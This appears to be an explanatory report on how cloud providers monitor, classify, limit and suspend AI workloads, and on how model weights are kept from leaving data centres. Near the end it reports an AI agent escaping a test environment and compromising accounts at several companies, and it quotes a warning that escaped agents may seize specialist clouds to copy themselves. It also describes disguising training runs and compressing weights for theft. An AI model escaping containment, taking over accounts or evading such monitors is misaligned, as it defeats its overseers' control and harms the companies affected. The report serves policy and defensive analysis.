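The provider can keep traffic between its data centres on its own cables, drop packets bound for particular addresses, and choose which neighbouring network receives its outgoing traffic. Beyond its network, other companies' routers determine where the packets go. Reconstructing their route later is difficult, partly because databases often list the wrong locations for routers. Among router addresses whose locations could be verified, *HLOC* (2017) found that measurements contradicted 44% of one database's entries and about 12%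 of another's.

The provider can limit what leaves its machines, but not what the recipient does next. If the company copies its finished model to a server in Singapore, that server can send it on to Shanghai within minutes, and the provider's records will show only the Singapore address.

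## Seeing what kind of work is running

A cloud provider owns the machines its customers use and keeps records of that use, so it has better evidence of what a customer is running than names and login addresses. Heim and colleagues sort the information a provider might consult into five layers, from details about the customer down to the customer's own code.

| Layer | Examples | Does the provider already hold it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
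|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it, yes |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster-level data | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Only by changing the work, which usually slows it down |
| Chip-level data | How busy the chips' cores and memory are | Some providers do | Only by changing the work, unless the customer controls the software that takes the readings |
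| Code and data | Programs, training data, settings | No | Unclear, since it depends on the method of inspection |

Customers can disguise their names and network addresses, but the provider's own systems record the chip-hours it bills. A customer who wants 10,000 chips has to get them from the provider, whatever name is on the account.

A customer can still split its chip-hours among several accounts under different names, so that each bill is accurate but shows only part of the total. The provider might notice this from its network records, because the chips in one training run exchange data constantly, and heavy traffic among supposedly unrelated accounts would suggest a single job.

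Chip-level readings are least dependable on bare metal, where the customer runs the operating system that collects them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that whoever controls the host machine can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters. To get round this, they tested giving the chip a calculation of known difficulty and timing the answer, which tends to come late if the chip is busy with other work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests securing the measurements in hardware, so that a regulator could be more confident that a report came from the chip in question. Until such chips exist, a bare-metal provider can use its network records and power-meter readings, which the customer's software can't edit.

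### Counting operations from the bill

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer has used. It relies on the same multiplication as a training-compute threshold.

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. The bill gives the number of chips and the time. The speed comes from the manufacturer's specification, about 989 trillion operations per second for numbers stored in 16 bits. The provider only has to guess how much of that speed the customer achieves. If it is 40%, the total is:

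10,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

Even if the chips ran at full speed for the whole 90 days, which doesn't happen in real training runs, the total would be about 7.7 × 10^25 operations. The provider can therefore use billing data alone to rule out a training run of 10^26 operations on these machines, but not one that reaches the European Union's threshold of 10^25, which the customer could do in about 29 days at 40% of full speed.

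This upper limit depends on the number format, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. An A100, the H100's predecessor, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits. Doubling the H100's speed in the same way raises the limit in the example to about 1.5 × 10^26. To reach 10^26, the customer would have to sustain 65% of the 8-bit maximum for three months, which is unlikely but possible. A careful provider would calculate the limit using the fastest format the chip supports.

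The regulator's estimates also depend on the assumed speed. Heim and colleagues say that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10^26 operations at 34% of maximum speed. With the 16-bit figure above, the customer would need about 38,000.

Heim and colleagues call an estimate based on chips and time a "theoretical" compute budget. An "empirical" one uses measurements, such as how busy each chip was or how much data it moved. These measurements can lower the estimate considerably if the customer left half its chips idle.

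Every operation uses energy, so power readings give some indication of how much computing is running, but the energy per operation varies with the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values in the calculation, all of which the customer can influence. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computing an inspector with only a power meter would have to allow for. In the worst case for A100 chips, it was 116% of what the machine could do at full speed in its declared number format. It can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. One schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. The figure fell to 5.9% when the inspector could rerun the declared work and the operator faced further restrictions. A cloud provider is better placed than this inspector because it knows how many chips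 the customer has and for how long.

All these methods measure a customer's total computing use. A total of 3.1 × 10^25 operations might come from one large training run, thirty small ones, or three months of answering users' questions.

### How to classify a workload

Workload classification means inferring the type of work from technical records. It is possible because training repeats a regular cycle. In each cycle, the chips run examples through the model, work backwards to find how each weight should change, and update the weights. When many chips share the job, they also exchange results, and power draw drops while they do. In a large training run, the cycle may repeat about once a second for weeks. Inference is less regular because it depends on what users request and when.

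Heim and colleagues propose a procedure that a provider begins before any customer is involved. The provider first lists the hardware configurations it rents out that are large enough to train a frontier model, of which there may be only a few. It then runs known training and non-training jobs on each one and records power draw, network traffic and chip use.

The provider then looks for features that separate the types. It might write a simple rule, such as "tens of thousands of chips, constantly busy, with little traffic to the outside world", or train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign new cases to a category. It tests either method on recordings it has set aside.

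When a real customer asks for one of these large arrangements, the provider verifies the customer's identity and asks what they plan to run. Once the work has started, the provider compares the answer with the classifier's result and investigates if the two disagree or the result is uncertain.

### What the experiments found

The result policy papers have cited most comes from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published recordings of 3,430 jobs in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, tracking seven measures for each chip, including power, temperature and memory use. Their best classifier reached about 93% accuracy from one-minute samples. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) raised this to just over 95% in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* by summarising each whole recording.

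This number is easy to overinterpret. It measures how accurately the classifiers told one type of neural network from another, for instance an image model from a language model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes it as accuracy in identifying AI training, but all the labelled jobs were AI training. The researchers had also run the jobs themselves, with standard software on one kind of chip. Weiss and colleagues seem to have divided their data by chip rather than by job, so recordings from the same job could appear in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier.

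Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a classifier could tell when a chip was training a model. They made 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, on nine types of Nvidia chip. The classifier used only routine readings, taken once a second, and was right 98.2% of the time. It identified 98.9% of training and mistook 3.06% of other work for training.

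They then spent five rounds trying to disguise training and improving the classifier. The improved classifier averaged about 95% accuracy on a type of disguise it had not seen before, but it did much worse in the hardest cases, where the evader had studied how it worked. Training spread across several chips was harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it. This is encouraging because all frontier training uses many chips, though the largest test used only eight.

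These results assume that the readings are genuine. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 instead of relying on the chip's own reports. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on AI models that were new to the classifier. They also tried four ways of disguising training. The classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time, and an extra test for the brief dip in power during a weight update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. Gargiulo and Kulp had an outside inspector in mind, but a cloud provider could attach the same probe to its bare-metal servers, where the customer controls the chip's reports.

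A single meter for a whole building would be cheaper. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and that a load of this size doesn't identify a building as an AI facility. The rhythm of the load may be more informative than its size. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second, and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. Only one of eight disguises worked well, and in small-scale training it required roughly two to four times as much computing to get the same result. But the study didn't include a real data centre, and the method also flags non-training loads with a similar rhythm.

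Another approach is to check whether a chip is doing what the customer declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by one chip during permitted work, then flagged any later current that looked different. The method needed no examples of training, and it flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings that contained hidden training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only half an hour of that time. If each chip in a 10,000-chip cluster had its own probe and the same false-alarm rate, the provider would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so it would have to combine the signals. The method also fails if the customer leaves some of its normal work out of the original recording or secretly trains a model while the recording is made.

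In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. Experiments since then make classification look much more practical than the MIT results did, at least for customers who aren't trying to hide their work. But none of these experiments involved thousands of chips rented to paying customers. The patterns will also change with new hardware and training methods. Reinforcement learning, for example, has a model produce many answers and then adjusts its weights according to how good they were, so it mixes inference with training.

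### Ten jobs among ten thousand

A classifier that is 95% accurate can still be wrong about nearly every job it flags. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are legally reportable training runs. If the classifier correctly identifies 95% of the reportable jobs and 95% of the others, it will flag 9 or 10 reportable jobs and about 500 that are not.

It will flag 9 or 10 of the reportable jobs and 5% of the other 9,990, or about 500 jobs. Fewer than one in fifty of the flagged jobs is reportable, so a provider that forwarded all of them to a regulator would report about 500 jobs a month that didn't need reporting. For this reason, Heim and colleagues worry that a 5% error rate may be too high.

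Rahman and Tajdari's error rates are better, but they would still produce about 306 false alarms. Even that figure is optimistic, because their classifier detects training of any size, and many of the 9,990 innocent jobs would be small training runs that it would correctly flag as training but that nobody has to report.

The provider can use its billing records to rule out most of these jobs before running a classifier. Suppose only 40 of the 10,000 jobs had enough chips for long enough to reach the threshold. All 10 reportable runs must be among those 40, provided the upper limit was calculated correctly and nobody split a run across accounts or providers.

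| What the provider checks | Reportable runs flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 jobs, at 95% | 9.5 | 499.5 |
| All 10,000 jobs, at Rahman and Tajdari's rates | 9.9 | 306 |
| The 40 largest jobs, at 95% | 9.5 | 1.5 |

(The fractions are averages over many months.)

Customer declarations reduce the work further. If 9 of the 10 customers with reportable runs declare them, the provider doesn't need a classifier to find those 9. That leaves 31 large jobs whose owners say they are doing something else, one of whom is lying. The classifier will probably flag that customer and one or two honest ones. A provider can ask two or three large customers for an explanation, but it could not ask 500.

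Customers who lie on the declaration are also the most likely to disguise their work, so the 95% detection rate, which was measured on ordinary jobs, may be much lower for them. The size filter is harder to evade because a disguise doesn't reduce the bill. If the disguise slows training down, the customer has to rent more chips or keep them for longer.

### What the records don't show

A provider that has correctly identified a large training run still doesn't know what the model is for. A model that finds weaknesses in software could help defenders or attackers, and its purpose doesn't affect how much power training uses. US export rules contain an exemption for recommender systems, which choose the videos or products an app shows, but a provider that sees only chip use and traffic may have to take the customer's word that a model qualifies.

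The provider also can't see what the training data contains. President Biden's 2023 order had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A provider's network records might show that a customer loaded 50 terabytes of data, but not whether it was DNA or novels. Nor can the provider see whether the developer ran a required safety test, or whether the model now in use is the one the regulator approved.

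To check some facts about a customer's work today, the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues reject this as a general solution because providers promise not to look without permission unless they need to keep their systems working or the law compels them. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let a customer prove a particular fact about its work without revealing the rest.

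Small-scale misuse is probably the biggest gap in what cloud providers can detect. A hundred H100s at 40% utilization can perform 10^23 operations in about a month, more than it took to train AlphaFold 2. A filter designed to find frontier training would exclude that job. Someone using a finished model to write malicious software may need only one chip, and their work would look much like that of any other customer running the same model.

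The gap may widen as developers get better performance from models after training. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that would normally take 10^26 training operations but might take only 10^24 if the model, in use, makes many attempts at each problem. The provider could see the extra inference on the bill, but it wouldn't count toward existing training-compute thresholds.

### After the alarm

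Even perfect monitoring doesn't stop training by itself. In Kimpson's tests, the monitor typically raised an alarm about three seconds after hidden training began, and the training carried on. At a real provider, someone would have to look at the alarm, question the customer, decide whether the contract or the law allowed a suspension, and send the command. A provider that did this on the third day of a 90-day run could prevent most of the training, but if it relied on a bill at the end, the model might already be finished and copied elsewhere.

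A provider can also control how much computing a customer does without observing the work. If it limits a customer to 10,000 H100s for 90 days, the customer can't perform more than about 1.5 × 10^26 operations on them, even in the 8-bit format. A limit of 6,000 chips would keep the total below 10^26, regardless of what the customer ran or claimed to be running.

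## Granting, limiting and cutting off computing power

The 6,000-chip limit that would keep a customer below 10^26 operations is a quota, which caps how many chips of one type an account may use at once. New customers usually start with a small quota and have to ask for more, so the provider can check them before raising it. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could refuse to supply enough chips for a reportable training run until the customer proves that it has notified the government.

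A quota doesn't reserve chips. The Independent Singapore's *Megaspeed customers may restore AI services within minutes* explains, citing Google Cloud, that a customer's quota can exceed the number of chips available at a location. A program called the scheduler decides which job gets which machines and when. A provider can use the scheduler to delay a customer's next job or give that job fewer machines.

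### Keys, links and power

Customers order, log in to and delete machines using credentials such as passwords and digital keys. If the provider revokes these, the customer loses control of its machines, but a program that is already running may keep running until the provider stops it separately. The cloud company Rackspace had to do both in November 2026, after intruders broke into its Spot platform. According to Fadilpašić's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* (2026), Rackspace revoked access tokens and removed the workloads the intruders had started inside customers' clusters. It then closed the service and gave customers a deadline to move.

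The provider also runs the fast links between servers. If it cuts them, a large training run stalls, but each server can still do small jobs on its own. In principle, a provider could therefore prevent large-scale training without disrupting a customer's website or payroll system. Cutting the links might barely affect a customer with a small model.

Cutting the power is the crudest method and the hardest to resist. A server usually contains a separate controller that lets the provider switch it off remotely, whatever software the customer has installed. The customer loses anything it hasn't saved to disk.

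How many of these methods a provider has depends on what it rents out.

| Arrangement | What the provider can do | What remains out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Shared virtual machines | Disconnect, stop or delete any machine from the layer beneath it | Stopping one program while the rest of the machine keeps running |
| Bare metal | Cut the network links, switch the server off, wipe it and rent it to someone else | Anything that requires access to the customer's operating system |
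| Customer-owned machines in a rented building | Cut the power, bar the customer's engineers from the building, and disconnect any internet line it supplies | Reassigning the machines, or cutting a line that another company supplies |
| Managed model service | Refuse a single request, slow down an account, withdraw a model | A copy of the model running elsewhere |

Even a customer that owns its machines may still rely on a cloud provider for a small, essential service. On 19 May 2026, Google suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. Railway kept its customers' programs on a mix of its own machines, Google's cloud and Amazon's. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) explain in *Incident Report* that everything on Google's cloud stopped at once, while the other machines kept running. But Railway's network relied on a service hosted at Google to find out which machine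 held which program. The network used a saved list until the entries began to expire. After that, nobody could reach any program on Railway, in any region.

Google restored Railway's access to the account within about 20 minutes of the first failures, but the machines were still off and the disks inaccessible. Railway had to wait for the disks, the network and the servers to come back one after another, and the outage lasted about eight hours. Undoing a suspension may therefore take much longer than imposing it, even when both companies want it undone.

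Khanduri and De Arkland describe the suspension as an automated action that affected many accounts and came without individual warnings. Google had given no public explanation when InfoQ (2026) covered the outage in May. Hale (2026) later reported in *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* that Google said it had been acting against cryptocurrency-mining abuse and had sent warnings earlier. Railway and Google disagree about the warnings. The suspension also took Railway's customers offline, although they had no contract with Google. Railway has since decided to keep Google only as a backup for its most important systems.

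### Stopping an account and stopping a model

Providers routinely suspend accounts for unpaid bills, spam and stolen credit cards. Heim and colleagues rate this "account-level" enforcement as highly feasible. They rate "model-level" enforcement, which means stopping a particular model wherever it runs, as currently impossible unless the provider looks at the customer's code or data.

A cloud provider's management system records accounts, machines and hours. It has no entry for a model, which is a set of files on a disk. Suppose a hospital group rents 200 accelerators under one account and uses them for three models: one that reads scans, one that answers patients' questions, and one that a regulator has just banned. The provider can suspend the account, which also stops the two permitted models, or it can ask the hospital which machines run the banned model and switch them off. The second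 method is much better for patients, but it relies on the hospital to tell the truth, and the hospital could restart the banned model on another of its machines the next morning.

A provider could search the disks for the banned model's files, but that would mean reading customer data. A customer could also defeat a simple search by encrypting the files or slightly altering the weights.

Large customers often divide their accounts into parts, which providers call projects or subscriptions, each with its own machines and bill. A provider can disable one part without looking inside it. This stops a single use if the customer has kept its uses in separate parts, which it probably did for its own accounting.

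A managed model service gives the provider much finer control. An automatic filter can block a request for help writing malware and let through the same customer's next question about tax. The provider can also withdraw a model from everyone at once. Filters make mistakes, since a question about a weakness in a program may come from someone trying to repair it. But a mistaken refusal denies the customer only one answer, so it is less harmful than a mistaken suspension, which may put the customer out of business.

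Theft is another reason to cut off something smaller than a whole account. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes criminals who steal the digital keys that companies use to reach AI models and resell the access. A thief who supplied one such service, Jet Night, made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars. Jet Night has had several outages, probably because victims found the thefts and revoked the keys. Revoking a key stops the thief and lets the victim carry on with a new one, whereas suspending the account would cut off the victim too.

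### A training run cut off on day 60

If a cloud provider suspends a customer that is training a large model, the damage depends mostly on whether the customer has saved its work somewhere else.

The customer in the earlier example rents 10,000 H100 chips for 90 days and expects to perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the whole rental costs $43.2 million. If the provider suspends the account at the end of day 60, the customer will already have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations and used $28.8 million of computing time.

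Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights and the other numbers it needs to continue from that point. If all the checkpoints are on the provider's disks, a suspended customer loses access to them along with the machines and has to start again. If the customer has a copy elsewhere, it loses only the work done since that copy. The Independent Singapore gives the example of a run that stops on day six when the latest usable copy is from day four, so the team has to repeat two days. The table assumes the same two-day gap, with an outside copy from the end of day 58. It also assumes that the customer takes 14 days to find and set up another cluster, and that training on half as many chips takes twice as long.

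| | Copy held elsewhere | No copy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Training to repeat | 2 days | 60 days |
| Cost of repeating it | $960,000 | $28.8 million |
| Finish on 10,000 chips at a new provider | Day 106 | Day 164 |
| Finish on 5,000 chips at a new provider | Day 138 | Day 254 |

A customer that has a copy of its work and moves to an equally large cluster finishes 16 days late, having spent 14 of those days finding the cluster. Without a copy, it finishes 74 days late. If the provider suspends the account but doesn't delete the files, the customer could still recover its work by winning an appeal.

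Keeping an outside copy isn't difficult. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a 7-terabyte checkpoint takes about an hour and a half to transfer, and 50 terabytes of training data takes about 11 hours. Finding 10,000 free chips with fast links between them is likely to take longer than moving the files.

A regulator should therefore not expect too much from a late cut-off. By day 60, the customer in this example had been past the European Union's threshold for about a month. The copy from day 58 is a working model, though probably weaker than the finished one would have been, and the customer can run it on far fewer chips than training required.

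Advance warning weakens a cut-off further. A customer with no outside copy can use a week's notice to copy everything, and the provider then loses much of its power over that customer. But a provider that gives no notice will sometimes do to an innocent customer what Google did to Railway. One compromise is to stop the machines immediately, preserve the disks, and let the customer appeal. Heim and colleagues also want any enforcement scheme to include appeals and a way for developers to correct violations. They list milder measures too, such as reducing a customer's computing power or switching off only the suspicious workload, which a provider could use while it investigates.

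### How Microsoft stopped an Israeli military unit

A provider needs authority to limit or cut off a customer's computing power. This usually comes from its terms of service, the standard contract that customers accept when they open an account. The terms forbid certain uses and let the provider suspend customers who break them. Providers write these terms themselves, so they could add rules on AI without waiting for a new law, as Heim and colleagues suggest.

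On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported claims that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) responded nine days later that its standard terms of service prohibited this kind of use, and it hired an outside law firm to investigate.

In late September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report. It had disabled some subscriptions belonging to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including their storage and AI services. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

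Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators never read the customer's content and instead used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Their evidence included information about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith also thanked The Guardian, because some of its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

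This is Microsoft's own account, but it fits what a provider can normally observe, which is the amount of data a customer stores, not its contents. Microsoft could act against one particular use without reading the content because journalists had already found people who knew what it was. A regulator using this method would need its own informants or inspectors.

Microsoft was also slow to act, making its announcement about seven weeks after the article. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes a later Guardian report that the unit, Unit 8200, appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. If this is right, Microsoft withdrew its services from the unit after the most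 important data had left, and the surveillance could continue with another provider.

### Nayara Energy and the European sanctions

Two months earlier, Microsoft had acted much faster against a customer in India. On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft has a 49.13% stake. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email and cloud services. The sanctions applied to Nayara whatever it did with its computers, so Microsoft only had to identify the customer, and nobody had to investigate what it was doing.

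Microsoft's authority to do this was less clear. According to Bar and Bench, Nayara argued that neither Indian law nor its contract with Microsoft allowed the suspension, and complained that it had lost access to its own data although it had paid for its licences. On 28 July, Nayara announced that it had asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to resume the services. In a statement reported by S&P Global, it accused Microsoft of acting solely on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions.

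Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing. IANS's *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025) quotes Microsoft as saying it was in talks with the European Union about "service continuity" for Nayara. The court then closed the case and, WorldECR (2025) reports, left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. Nayara describes this as a result in its favour, but because the services were already back, the court seems not to have ruled on whether the suspension was lawful.

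The data stayed with Microsoft throughout. Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) quotes Nayara as saying that its data was fully intact and its business was not disrupted, a more positive account than the one it had given the court.

Microsoft could still keep the account suspended after the lawsuit, but within two days it was no longer willing to, probably because it had to weigh European sanctions against an Indian court and its Indian customers. A provider that operates in many countries will often face such conflicts, so a regulator in one of them can't assume that an account will stay suspended.

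### The Nimbus contract

Some customers have enough bargaining power to make a provider give up, in advance, its right to restrict their service. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military. In October 2025 +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian published an investigation based partly on leaked documents from Israel's Finance Ministry. According to +972's article, the contract forbids the two companies from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use violates their terms of service or the companies change their policies. The article says they would face legal action and heavy financial penalties if they did.

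A ministry analysis reportedly says that Israel may use any service as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Officials had worried that pressure from employees, shareholders or foreign courts might lead Google and Amazon to cut Israel off. The two companies reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept these conditions.

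Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. A spokesperson said the company had been "very clear" about the contract and the terms that govern it, that nothing had changed, and that the report was another attempt to falsely imply otherwise. Amazon said it respects its customers' privacy, doesn't discuss its relationships with them without their consent, and has no "visibility into their workloads". Israel's Finance Ministry said the companies had "stringent contractual obligations" to protect Israel's vital interests, but refused to discuss confidential terms.

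The Nimbus contract isn't public, so outsiders can't check its exact wording, which matters here. The Intercept (2024) reported that Nimbus operates under "Adjusted Terms of Service" instead of Google's usual ones, which fits the later reporting. The digital rights group EFF wrote to both companies about Nimbus in late 2024 and complained more than a year and a half later that neither had taken meaningful action.

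If the reporting is accurate, Google and Amazon can still switch the machines off, but doing so would break a contract. Microsoft was in a better position because its standard terms prohibited the use it wanted to stop, and its contracts with Israel were separate from Nimbus. The developers of the most powerful AI models are also very large customers, who negotiate their contracts instead of accepting the standard terms. A rule that relied on terms of service might therefore apply fully to a student with one chip and hardly at all to a developer with 100,000. A law could set minimum terms that no customer can negotiate away, though Heim and colleagues, writing about the United States in 2024, thought the government would need new authority before it could require providers to halt training runs.

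### AI training and AI agents in 2026

In 2026 the clearest threat to AI training on rented machines came from government restrictions on providers. A US export rule of November 2026 restricts data centres abroad from renting large amounts of advanced American computing power to companies headquartered in China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that providers have 90 days to apply for a licence, and quotes one provider's executive complaining that nobody knew how to apply. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call that month that the rule would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next models. He predicted delays but did not say that any training run had already stopped.

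Providers also depend on chip suppliers, and may drop a Chinese customer they could legally keep if a supplier objects. Outlook India's *Nvidia Chip Sellers Warn Neoclouds Against Serving Chinese Firms*, citing CNBC, reports that sellers of Nvidia's chips told specialist AI clouds they could lose access to new chips if they rented even part of their capacity to Chinese firms. Nvidia's earlier policy was to refuse sales to customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese companies.

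A customer can also lose access to computing power when a government acts against its provider. On 23 November the US government put Megaspeed, a Singapore provider, on the Entity List over concerns that advanced chips might reach unauthorised users. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The listing restricts what suppliers may send to Megaspeed but does not order it to disconnect its customers. The Independent Singapore advised those customers to plan for an interruption but did not report that any had lost service. A business with a working copy of its chatbot at another provider might be back online within minutes, while a team in the middle of a training run could wait much longer for enough chips.

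AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, raise a different problem because they may use computing power that neither they nor their developers have rented. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and spent days inside the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters' *OpenAI finds evidence other AI agents escaped containment* (2026) reports that the agent also compromised accounts at four other companies, including Modal, a New York cloud company. According to Reuters, OpenAI realised what its agent had done only after Hugging Face had contained the attack. OpenAI has said this account contains inaccuracies but has not specified them.

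Suspending an account does little to stop an AI agent that uses stolen accounts, because each account is in a victim's name and the agent may have another ready. The provider would have to find and remove every workload the agent had started, as Rackspace did with its human intruders.

A provider can cut off computing power remotely only if it still controls its own management layer. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, as warning that specialist AI clouds have "limited cybersecurity" and that the next agents to escape will try to take one over to run more copies of themselves. An intruder with full access to the management layer could raise its own quota, create new accounts and revoke the engineers' credentials. The provider's staff might then have to go into the data centre and turn off the power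 by hand.

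## Controlling where data goes and who can read it

Turning off the power stops a customer's work but leaves the customer's data on the disks. Whether the provider can read that data depends mostly on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can unscramble it.

### From upload to deletion

Suppose a drug company in Munich rents a cluster in Frankfurt from an American provider and trains a model on 50 terabytes of laboratory records. The company's software normally encrypts the records for the upload. If they go straight to a program on one of the company's rented machines, the provider carries only encrypted data. If they go to the provider's storage service, the provider's server decrypts them on arrival and usually encrypts them again, with a key that the provider holds, before writing them to disk.

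The provider typically keeps several copies of the data in case a disk fails. It can move them to another building or country, although the contract may forbid this.

During training, the servers pass data to one another over the provider's network and hold it in memory in readable form while the chips process it. The provider can save a virtual machine's whole memory, but to get the same data from a bare-metal server, its staff would have to tamper with the server itself.

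Finally, the company downloads the finished model and asks the provider to delete everything. Backups may survive for weeks, and the company has to take the provider's word that they are gone. But if only the company has the encryption key, it can make every copy unreadable by destroying it.

| Step | Can the provider block or slow it? | Can it copy or move the data? | Can it read the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
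| Upload | Yes, once the data reaches its network | Yes | Only if the encryption ends at one of its own servers |
| Storage | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has the key |
| Movement between machines | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the customer or the hardware encrypts the links |
| Processing | Yes, by pausing or stopping the machine | Yes on virtual machines, with difficulty on bare metal | Yes, unless the hardware protects the memory |
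| Output | Yes, until the data leaves its network | Yes | Only if the customer sends it unencrypted |
| Deletion | Yes, by delaying it | Yes, from any remaining copy | Yes, if it has the key |

A provider can carry data without being able to read it, and reading data doesn't help it retrieve a copy that has already been sent elsewhere. In this example, the provider could stop an encrypted model from leaving Frankfurt without knowing what the file was. Once the file reached Munich, the provider couldn't delete it, even if it had read the whole file beforehand. A court could order the company to delete its copy, but that depends on the court's power over the company.

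### How long a model takes to leave

Since nobody can reliably recall a stolen model, AI companies try to make it hard to get one out. One method is an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a data centre or part of one. It takes advantage of the size of model weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, fills one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. The time it needs to leave is:

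time in seconds = size in bits ÷ bits per second

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

A thief could finish copying the model at 10 gigabits per second before anyone had read the first alarm, but at 1 megabit per second they would have to go unnoticed for three months. The limit also works regardless of how the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that.

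The table is too optimistic, because Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that weights can be compressed considerably. They also tested hidden watermarks in the weights, which help an owner recognise a stolen model but not recover it.

Egress limits are harder to use on a model that serves the public, because the limit has to leave room for the model's answers. Suppose a cluster answers a million people a day and sends each of them ten pages of text, or about 30 kilobytes, for a total of 30 gigabytes a day. With the limit set at that level, a thief would need 33 days to copy out a one-terabyte model, even using the whole connection. But if each person also receives a one-megabyte image, the cluster has to send about a terabyte a day, and a limit that high would let the whole model out in a day.

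Several methods could tighten the limit without cutting off users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the text, which shrinks more easily than weights do. It also proposes that the most capable model give only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that a server send messages only in response to incoming requests, and that a monitor check whether outgoing messages came from the model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes making all other software reach the model through one narrow interface and placing defences against theft there.

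### What RAND and the AI companies have done

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, defined five levels of security. The highest, Security Level 5, is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable governments. RAND's recommendations for reaching it included physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues turned this into a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (March 2026). Machines that work directly with the most sensitive weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. Hardware would cap the data leaving an enclave, even if the monitoring failed. Staff would have to carry anything over the cap out on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might rule out training one model across several sites. They also assume that the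 weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They hope AI companies can reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

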